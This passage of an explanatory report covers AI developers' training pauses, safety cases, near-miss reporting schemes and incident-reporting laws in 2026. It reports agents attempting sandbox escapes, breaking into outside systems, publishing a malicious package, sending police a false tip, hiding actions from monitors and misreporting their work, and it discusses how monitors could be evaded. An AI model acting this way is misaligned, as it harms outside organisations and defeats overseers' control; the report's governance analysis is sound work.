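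Anthropic's later conditions were the most specific. Before restarting its own cybersecurity tests, it added a classifier that detects escape attempts, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside evaluators who test unreleased models with weakened safeguards must commit to using a hardened sandbox with no internet by default, and to keeping the keys to the model outside the sandbox. Before a run, they have the model try to break out under close supervision, and they confirm that the task has a solution. They also state limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as facts about the environment, which may turn out to be false. By the end of August, the outside evaluations had resumed, but some training environments still needed a manual review or a better classifier. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*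 (2026) also covers these pauses.

Anthropic reported that no model had compromised a system outside the sandbox, but this does not mean that none had tried. *Anthropic Has Some Alignment Problems* fairly objects that every attempt is a failure of alignment, and that blocking one helps only if a person then investigates.

#### OpenAI's two restarts

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced OpenAI's first pause on 18 August. It described network controls designed to keep one compromised component from opening a way to the internet. The largest run restarted on 28 August. On 20 September, a configuration error gave a research model in training limited internet access, and OpenAI paused again.

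OpenAI had better evidence for the second restart because it had attacked the defences as well as improving them. Its agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's conclusion that agents had no route to the internet they "could trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". This does not rule out routes that are hard to exploit, or easy ones that a monitor would catch.

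OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research reported that they had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during an earlier pilot review. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitor. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

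OpenAI also withheld a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI called the previous version, GPT-6 Astra, its most aligned model. In a test built from the Hugging Face attack, GPT-6 Astra never tried to break into surrounding systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of runs. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal in an interview quoted by Mowshowitz that GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had done and pushed ahead without asking permission. OpenAI still hopes to train later models from the same base. A rule against releasing a model that does worse than its predecessor on honesty or on staying within its task would have caught this case.

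### Safety cases before training

On 28 September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI proposed a more demanding condition, that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the practice to safety-critical industries, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already suggested that developers use it for decisions about building models as well as releasing them. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can soon be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants.

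A safety case might claim that a training run will harm nobody outside the company. Three claims could support this: the model cannot leave its sandbox, the monitor would detect it if it did, and staff could then stop it in time. If each of these safeguards fails 5% of the time and the failures are independent, all three fail together once in 8,000 occasions. But if there is a 1% chance that a single flaw, such as a fault in a shared service, defeats all three, the chance of harm rises to about one in 100. Most of the work on a safety case should therefore go into looking for such a flaw.

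OpenAI's guidelines offer some protection against unforeseen failures. They call for written dissents and pre-mortems, approval from the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and the ability to return to an earlier version of the model. The Indian Express adds that investigators should have transcripts in storage that nobody can alter, and that developers should not proceed if a model's ability to recognize tests reaches a set level. OpenAI's guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of the finished model. Mowshowitz thinks even the full list would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, and he objects that it does not count a prevented attempt as an incident.

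By 18 November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases into its process. An outside assessment by Apollo Research, meant to complement them, will examine four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it.

### Developers as their own judges

In nearly all these decisions, the developer wrote the condition, measured the result and decided whether it had passed. Under OpenAI's framework, an internal safety group makes recommendations that the company's leaders can approve or reject, with oversight from a board committee. In November the company wrote that its decisions "may be reviewed" with that group, which does not make review a requirement. *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) had already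 criticised the thin justification for developers' thresholds and the lack of accountability when a developer wrongly rates its own model as safe. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* found in November 2026 that developers still ran much of the testing.

A developer can also withdraw a condition. Anthropic committed to pausing training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, but rolled that commitment back in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It still paused work that summer. OpenAI had a written framework, but it admits in its technical report on the Hugging Face attack that early signals could have triggered a faster response. On this evidence, a developer may pause without a written commitment, and having one does not guarantee that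 it will pause in time.

In the developers' defence, they know their systems best, and they stopped profitable work without a regulator's order. An outsider in July would probably not have known what to stop. The pauses also uncovered real faults. But both companies appear to have set most of the conditions for restarting after they had stopped. By then, they were losing money and ground to competitors each day, which puts pressure on even well-intentioned companies to restart.

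Outside assessors can reduce the harm from failures nobody foresaw. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information, but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable. They may publish what employees tell them only if OpenAI formally attests to it or they can establish it independently, and they can report a refusal to attest. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have less access than employees, although Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged employee-level access in September.

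Reports that appear months later can expose a bad restart only after it has happened, so it would be more useful for an assessor to confirm one or two conditions before work resumes. METR and Redwood's unverified repairs are a good place to start, since the people who found the weaknesses could test whether they can still exploit them.

Competitive pressure would also ease if all developers faced the same conditions. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, reports that OpenAI now wants developers to show that their safeguards are adequate at a series of common thresholds, beginning with how well people can monitor a model. The proposal does not specify where the first threshold lies or how a developer would pass it.

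## Getting near misses reported and shared

When an operator investigates a near miss and fixes its cause, only that operator's agents become safer. Other operators running similar agents will face the same hazard unprepared unless somebody warns them. The first report usually has to come from an employee, who may have little to gain by making it.

### Inside the organisation

University chemists have dealt with this problem for longer than AI companies have. In 2010 a graduate student at Texas Tech University lost three fingers when a compound exploded during an attempt to make a larger batch. According to C&EN's *How to capture and use near-miss lab-incident reports in academia*, federal investigators found that documenting and sharing the lessons from two earlier, less severe incidents could have helped prevent the explosion. The university then built a web portal where anyone on campus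 can describe a safety concern in their own words and attach photos.

A reporting system can be useful without many reports. An analysis of five years of chemistry reports at the University of Minnesota covered only 85, about one every three weeks. Any one spill would have looked like clumsiness, but because several people reported spilling waste when a transport cart tipped over, staff could identify the cause and fix it.

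The people most likely to notice an agent's near misses are the users whose work it spoils, the engineer on call, the reviewers who read alerts, and any outside firm that builds its evaluations. They should all send their reports to one small team that doesn't run the agents or write anyone's performance review. The form should take two minutes and cover only what the agent did, what stopped it and why the reporter was concerned, since the harness can attach the trace. The team also needs the authority to pause a run. OpenAI staff noticed the agents' message board weeks before the Hugging Face attack, but the runs continued.

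Fear of being identified and punished is one of the main reasons people do not report, and Wei and Heim cite research showing that the fear persists even in anonymous systems. They also find a consensus that nobody should face punishment for reporting their own near miss. An operator can put this in writing by promising not to discipline people for honest mistakes they report promptly, with exceptions for deliberate violations and hiding evidence. The promise has to cover embarrassing cases, such as an engineer who approved a deletion without reading the request. Without that engineer's account, an investigator may wrongly conclude that the request itself was unclear.

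People who report near misses also need a reply, because those who never hear back will reasonably conclude that reporting is a waste of time. A first reply within a day can confirm that someone has read the report, and a second within two weeks can explain what changed or why nothing did.

Managers can undo all of this by treating each report as a failure. If agents have N near misses in a quarter and staff report a share r of them, managers see

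reports = N × r.

Suppose there are 40 near misses and staff report half of them, which makes 20 reports. A manager with a target of 10 reports can halve the number of near misses, which takes months of engineering, or discourage staff from reporting until they report only 25% of near misses. The count is the same either way. It can also rise when agents become safer. If a new reporting scheme raises the share reported from 25% to 75% while better safeguards cut near misses from 40 to 32, reports rise from 10 to 24.

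It is better to set targets for r itself. An operator can estimate r by taking the near misses that a monitor found and an employee must also have seen, then counting how many of them employees reported. If they reported 6 of 20, r is about 30%. This estimate will be too high if people mostly report what they expect the monitor to catch, but a rise from one year to the next would still be encouraging.

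### How aviation does it

A pilot who strays into the wrong airspace can report the mistake to the US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which has run since 1975. Controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can use it too.

1. The report goes to NASA, which has no power over pilots' licences. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which does, outsourced the whole system.
2. NASA's analysts read the report and may call the reporter with questions. They then remove the details that would identify anyone and send back the part of the form that bears the reporter's name, stamped with the date, as proof of filing.
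3. The FAA does not use the report to punish the reporter, unless it concerns a crime or an accident. If the FAA learns of the violation in some other way, it can still record a violation, but it waives the fine or suspension if the reporter filed within ten days, acted inadvertently and has had no violation in the previous five years.
4. NASA sends alerts to whoever can remove the hazard, such as an airport or a manufacturer. It also publishes a monthly newsletter and a database of reports without names.

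According to Wei and Heim, the system has received more than two million reports and revealed information that was not available elsewhere. They attribute its success to these protections and to the FAA's decision to involve the industry early in the design.

Some of this would transfer easily to AI agents. A body with no power to fine operators could receive the reports, return proof of filing and send out alerts. The alerts could be more useful than aviation's, because an operator can turn a description of what an agent did into a test and run it on its own agents the same day.

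Removing identities from reports is harder in AI than in aviation. The United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots, but only a few companies train the most capable models, and readers would know at once which one had sent a report that mentions 1,200 agents on an improvised message board. Anonymity would work better for the thousands of companies that use agents, because almost any of them could have sent a report of an agent that shortened a recovery period.

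Immunity is even harder to provide. A pilot mainly fears losing a licence, and the agency that could suspend it has promised not to. Most companies that run agents have no such regulator. They fear lawsuits, lost customers and breached contracts, and no agency can protect them from those. Only a legislature could grant equivalent protection, for example by barring the use of near-miss reports in court while still letting anyone prove the underlying facts by other means.

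The Federal Railroad Administration closely copied aviation's reporting programme, and NASA ran it too, but only 23 of about 800 US railway companies took part. Some later withdrew because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that a programme for AI would do much better. Developers compete fiercely and are reluctant to share technical details, agents cause problems in many industries at once, and AI companies have almost no trade unions, which help to run some of the FAA's other reporting programmes. A regulator that worked as closely with AI developers as the FAA does with airlines might also come to serve the developers' interests.

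### Voluntary or mandatory, confidential or public

Wei and Heim published a framework with RAND in November 2025 that divides the design of a reporting system into seven choices. They compared systems in nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They do not recommend a single design for AI. The last column of the table below applies their evidence to near misses involving agents.

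| Dimension | Options | Reasonable choice for near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning, or accountability for harm | Learning, with a separate system for accountability |
| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, employees, companies, outsiders and governments | Employees and companies, to a body that cannot punish them |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Safety and security, with a field for the cause |
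| How far the risk developed | Hazard, exposed hazard, near miss or harm | Near misses, and the hazards behind them |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary |
| Identity of the reporter | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential, so that analysts can ask questions |
| What follows | Sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Sharing without names |

Whether a reporting system is meant for learning or for accountability largely determines the rest of its design. Few systems combine the two, because a company will not volunteer its mistakes to an agency that fines it for them.

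Mandatory reporting works well for serious harm. One study that Wei and Heim cite found that when US states required companies to report data breaches to their attorneys general, consumer complaints of identity theft fell by an average of 10.1%. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report thefts even when the thief had also taken the key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints fell by 13.1%. Vague definitions also let companies avoid reporting. When US car safety rules were unclear about which documents manufacturers had to hand over, manufacturers denied that defects existed or that the defects concerned safety.

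Near misses are difficult to cover with a reporting mandate because they are numerous and hard to define. One estimate puts them at up to 300 for every harmful event. If a mandate brought in 50 reports of harm a year, extending it to near misses at that ratio would add 15,000, many of which companies would write mainly to meet legal requirements. A company could also avoid filing reports by looking for fewer near misses. It therefore makes sense to require reports of serious harm and encourage reports of near misses, as most of the industries do.

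Confidential reports are usually more useful than anonymous ones, since an analyst cannot ask an anonymous reporter which credentials the agent held. But if an agent has affected an outsider, that person should receive a full account, however the report is handled. Public databases of AI incidents are not enough. They often lack the details needed to learn from an event, and Wei and Heim find that they also lack support from industry. Eight of the nine industries have built more than a public database.

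No single group sees every incident. One analysis estimated that the FAA's systems captured 91% of collisions between aircraft and wildlife. Most reports came through one main channel, but air traffic staff supplied 7% of the total and added information to another 7%. In a European poll, 81% of consumers who had a problem with a product told the shop or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a government agency. If users of agents behave similarly, most complaints will reach the company that sells the application, not the developer of the model, so the two need an agreement to pass them on. Outside researchers also have to work out which company to tell. MIT's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* presents a working demonstration of a shared channel for their reports, developed after trials with hundreds of testers at the hacking conference DEF CON.

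### The SAFE proposal

The most detailed industry plan came out on 4 August 2026, two weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of technology companies and their customers, published a draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat led the drafting. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) cites the aviation system as a model and describes the aim as shared learning, not blame or enforcement.

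According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, members would have to report when an AI system gains access to a third party's system without authorisation, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that this is unauthorised. They would also report certain near misses. The agent's beliefs would make no difference, because "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable". Claude Mythos 5 published its malicious package after concluding that it was in a simulation, but under the draft the event would still have to be reported.

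The requirement to report continued probing is well chosen because it applies before anyone has confirmed a breach, which gives operators a reason to stop as soon as they suspect one. It could also give them a reason to avoid becoming suspicious, so the exchange would need some way to check when staff first had cause for concern.

After a reportable event, members would have to keep nine categories of evidence, including prompts, traces, tool calls, permissions, credentials and records of human approval. They would then follow this timetable, which combines the accounts in Axios and Cybersecurity Dive.

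| Action | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Tell affected organisations | As soon as possible, and within 72 hours for customers whose data was credibly exposed |
| Send a confidential first report to SAFE | Four business days |
| Publish a preliminary factual report | 30 days, where security, law and the investigation allow |
| Report on the repair | 90 days |

This staged approach gives investigators time. In its slides in NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns against deadlines too short for a thorough analysis. OpenAI published its technical report on the Hugging Face attack 36 days after first disclosing the attack, so 30 days for a preliminary account seems achievable. Wei and Heim suggest a similar arrangement for mandatory reports, in which the company sends a quick notice and can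 correct it later.

SAFE would look for failures that recur across members and recommend controls for them. Where appropriate, it could also publish tests, detection rules and policies that software can apply directly. A member whose agent had never misbehaved in a particular way could then run the test to see whether it would.

#### No legal protection

The SAFE draft includes no safe harbour, a legal guarantee that what a company voluntarily discloses will not be used against it. TinyFish's *flight recorders without immunity* argues that this leaves out the condition that makes aviation reports honest. Aviation rules give pilots immunity, and an independent agency removes their names from the reports. SAFE offers neither protection but demands the full operational record.

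The alliance is counting on companies to join anyway, because the cybersecurity industry is used to sharing information about threats. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies wanted to share.

That reasoning is only partly convincing. Information about threats usually describes what an attacker did, whereas a SAFE report would describe what the company's own agent did to somebody else, so it would be far more useful to a lawyer suing the company. The organisations that raised no objections had also chosen to join the alliance, and SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not joined.

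SAFE also differs from ASRS in the kind of evidence it would collect. Justin Boitano, another Nvidia executive, calls the harness the agent's flight recorder, but ASRS mostly relies on what people write in their own words. In the United States, a separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, uses flight recorder data to investigate accidents. SAFE would ask companies to volunteer the kind of evidence that aviation investigators collect after a crash. That would make its analyses better than any ASRS could produce from a pilot's letter, but companies would also have more to fear from sharing it.

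TinyFish's *what the evidence list actually defines* objects that a list of required evidence also determines which events an institution can recognise. A company that never logged human approvals could not show that a person had approved the wrong action, and the exchange might blame the model by default. This is a reason to treat missing evidence as a finding, but not to abandon the list.

SAFE could reduce the legal risk by requiring only a short account, with the names removed, for near misses that affected nobody outside the company, and the full record for breaches of other organisations. The alliance's draft was open for public comment in August 2026. Without the three largest developers of agents, SAFE could still help the companies that use their models, but those companies cannot report what happens in training or explain why a model behaved as it did.

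### The ten federal practices

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for incidents that occur while organisations train or evaluate highly capable agents. An executive order requires these US agencies to call AI "super intelligence", or SI, in such documents.

They define an "SI control incident" as an event in which agents take significant actions that nobody told them to take and that compromise the operator's limits on the task or its means of human oversight. In a near miss, no such incident occurred, but one was either imminent or a risk that the operator could reasonably have foreseen. The definition sensibly covers limits that are "explicit or implicit". Nobody had told the agent that wrote to the Philadelphia police not to submit forms, but an operator could hardly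 argue that false testimony was part of its task.

The word "significant" is open to dispute. Anthropic and the police would probably disagree about whether it applied to the tip. If the agencies want comparable reports, they will need to publish worked examples, including some that fall just below the threshold.

The practices cover five phases. Those below, from National Law Review's account, bear most directly on learning from an event.

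| Phase | Practices | What operators should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 2 | Score severity, run drills and open a channel for reports from outside |
| Detect | 2 | Attack their own monitors, and treat an agent's output as a possible attack on the monitor |
| Respond | 2 | Keep refused tool calls, have people verify the key facts, cross-check them with models from a different model family, and look for the same failure in similar agents |
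| Recover | 1 | Replay the incident to confirm that the new controls would have caught it |
| Report | 3 | Tell affected parties, meet legal duties, inform the government voluntarily and tell the public where appropriate |

The agencies add that recovery from incidents during training should not reinforce the behaviour or make it harder to detect later. Mowshowitz similarly worries that repeated patching may teach a model to hide what it does.

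A voluntary report should include the agent's unsanctioned action and what caused it, as well as which system the agent compromised. Readers of a conventional security report would learn that an attacker used a stolen credential, and would change it without asking why an agent went looking for one.

#### Outsiders

The practices have drawn criticism for excluding actions that an attacker instructed, as described earlier, and also for their intended audience. A co-founder of the security firm Mitiga, who made the criticism in TechRadar, counts about 30 incidents that four developers disclosed between July and October. About half reached an outside party, and none of the affected organisations he lists was training or evaluating an agent at the time. The practices advise developers to notify such organisations and share timelines and transcripts with them, but give the organisations little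 guidance on what to do next.

This matters because the developer can revoke its own credentials, but not an access token that the agent created in someone else's system. The affected organisation has to find and remove such tokens, along with any packages the agent published or notes it left for other agents. The executive also proposes that companies publish near misses from their own use of agents, because only they can see what an agent's calls did to their systems. His firm sells services for this kind of work, but the recommendations are sound whoever carries them out.

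#### Who receives the reports

Companies that follow the practices would send voluntary reports to the NSA and to a centre within NIST, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Neither body regulates AI developers, so the arrangement formally resembles NASA's role in aviation. But pilots trust NASA partly because it is insulated from the people who might use their reports. *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (Associated Press, 2026) cites two unnamed former officials who say CAISSI's officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre has no permanent leader, has stopped publishing its research and receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets.

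Closer ties to the president could bring the centre more money and influence, but they could also discourage companies from reporting embarrassing near misses, because a company will want to know who else will read its report. ASRS also keeps people reporting by publishing what it learns, and a centre that publishes nothing offers them little in return.

MeriTalk reports that NIST will set up a community of interest on incident management for exchanging lessons, following a May workshop with more than 400 participants. NIST will also examine what its existing guidance on sharing information needs to cover for AI incidents. Eurasia Review argues that incident records also need to be comparable between countries. The July tests at the UK's AI Security Institute support this, since the institute tested American models that contacted outsiders who could have been in any country. A common record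 would give the agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, how people contained it and what followed.

### What the law requires

Laws on AI incidents mostly concern serious harm, so they cover few near misses.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most capable models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Three of the four kinds of incident the law lists involve harm. The first is death or injury caused by a developer losing control of a model. The second is death or injury caused by somebody stealing or tampering with a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law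 defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

The remaining category requires no harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception during tests designed to provoke it does not count. A few near misses could qualify, but a developer can easily argue that its own case did not demonstrate a materially greater risk.

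SB 53's rules on employees may do more than its other provisions to get near misses reported. The law protects staff responsible for safety who report a serious danger, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel and monthly updates on what the company has done about their concern. The duty to send updates is unusually specific, and operators outside California could adopt it for ordinary near misses.

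New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It follows California's approach closely but gives developers 72 hours to report. Congress is also considering a 72-hour deadline for reporting security incidents at large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon, according to The Vanguard USA.

The European Union has two sets of reporting duties. The first, in Article 73 of its AI Act, requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, to report serious incidents. Providers usually have 15 days to report, but less for deaths and disruption of critical infrastructure. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, so this duty presumably has little practical effect until then.

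The amendments did not postpone the separate duties on the most capable general-purpose models, whose developers must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. Developers can comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which allows two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Under the code, a company that reports a serious incident should include patterns from its monitoring that seem connected to the incident, such as data on near misses. The company therefore has a reason to keep such data, but no duty to send it to anyone before a serious incident happens.

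Applying the definitions to four events is one way to compare them. The results are interpretations of the published terms, and a regulator or court might disagree.

| Event | SAFE draft | Federal practices | California's SB 53 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent tries to kill every process on a shared machine, and a timeout stops it | Only if the near-miss rule covers internal systems | Near miss | No | No |
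| An agent sends police a false tip, which lands in a spam folder | Possibly, as a near miss | Near miss, or an incident if "significant" | No | No |
| Agents break into another company's production systems | Yes | Incident | Only if the deception clause applies | Probably, as a serious breach |
| A hostile email makes an agent leak customers' records | Yes | No, because an adversary instructed it | No | Depends on the harm |

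A company that files a voluntary report may also start the countdown to a legal reporting deadline. If it sends SAFE a first report after four business days, a regulator could later use that report to show when the company became aware of the event. The Frontier Model Forum's slides advise against designing information sharing that accidentally triggers reporting duties. Legislators could remove the problem by stating that a near-miss report does not by itself count as awareness of a serious incident. Until they do, a company's lawyers should compare the legal and voluntary deadlines before an event, so that engineers don't have to wait for a legal opinion during one.

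### How long disclosure takes

In 2026, AI companies disclosed incidents much later than these proposals would require. One of OpenAI's agents got into the Medicare portal of Services Australia, the agency that runs the country's public health insurance. According to the TechRadar article, OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the breach, six days before logs kept for the usual 90 days would have expired. TechRadar also reported that Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May.

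Delays like these include both the time taken to notice an event and the time taken to report it, and a notification deadline shortens only the second. In the Philadelphia case, Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and another nine to tell the police. SAFE's deadline of four business days, if it runs from discovery, would have saved only a few days. A company with poor monitoring could meet every deadline and still tell victims months after the event, so any reporting system should collect both the date of the event and the date the operator discovered it.

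Manifold Security, a company that sells security for AI agents, has published a ledger of publicly reported incidents in which agents took harmful actions that their operators had not intended. As of 30 October it listed 59 incidents, dated from July 2025 to September 2026. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, the median time from an agent's first action to public disclosure was 70 days. Only 24% of the disclosures gave the full root cause, and 12% gave the exact model and version.

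This count comes from Manifold, a vendor that benefits if disclosure looks inadequate. Manifold also decided what counted as a full root cause, and another reader might be more generous. The total also depends on who is counting, since the Mitiga executive's tally exceeds 80 incidents even though it covers fewer months.

The median also makes companies look faster at disclosing incidents than they are. An incident from early September could appear in the ledger only if someone disclosed it within about eight weeks, so slower disclosures of recent incidents are missing, as are incidents that companies never disclose. Manifold could reduce the bias by reporting the median only for incidents at least a year old, though that would leave few cases to count.

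If a disclosure omits the model version, other operators cannot tell whether they are running the same one. If it omits the root cause, they can copy the fix but cannot judge whether their own system needs it. Developers can legitimately withhold some details, because an exact description of how an agent got past a safeguard could help an attacker. They can still disclose the model and version, the boundary crossed, the kind of cause and the layer that failed, and send further details privately to operators who need them.

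Hal Lonas, chief technology officer at the identity verification company Trulioo, told IT Brew that 70 days "might as well be two years", although he accepts that a company may need time to fix the weakness first. That need can justify a delay in telling the public, but seldom in telling the organisation that the agent entered, which may still have an open account or a malicious package on its systems.

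Customers can settle some of this in advance through their contracts. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in the May workshop saw a need for stronger contract terms on notification and on each vendor's responsibilities. A useful clause would require the vendor to notify the customer within 72 hours of discovering an event, share the relevant part of the trace, and keep the rest until the customer finishes investigating.

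A police department that has never bought an agent has no such contract. It can publish an address for security reports and make sure someone reads them, as the TechRadar article recommends.
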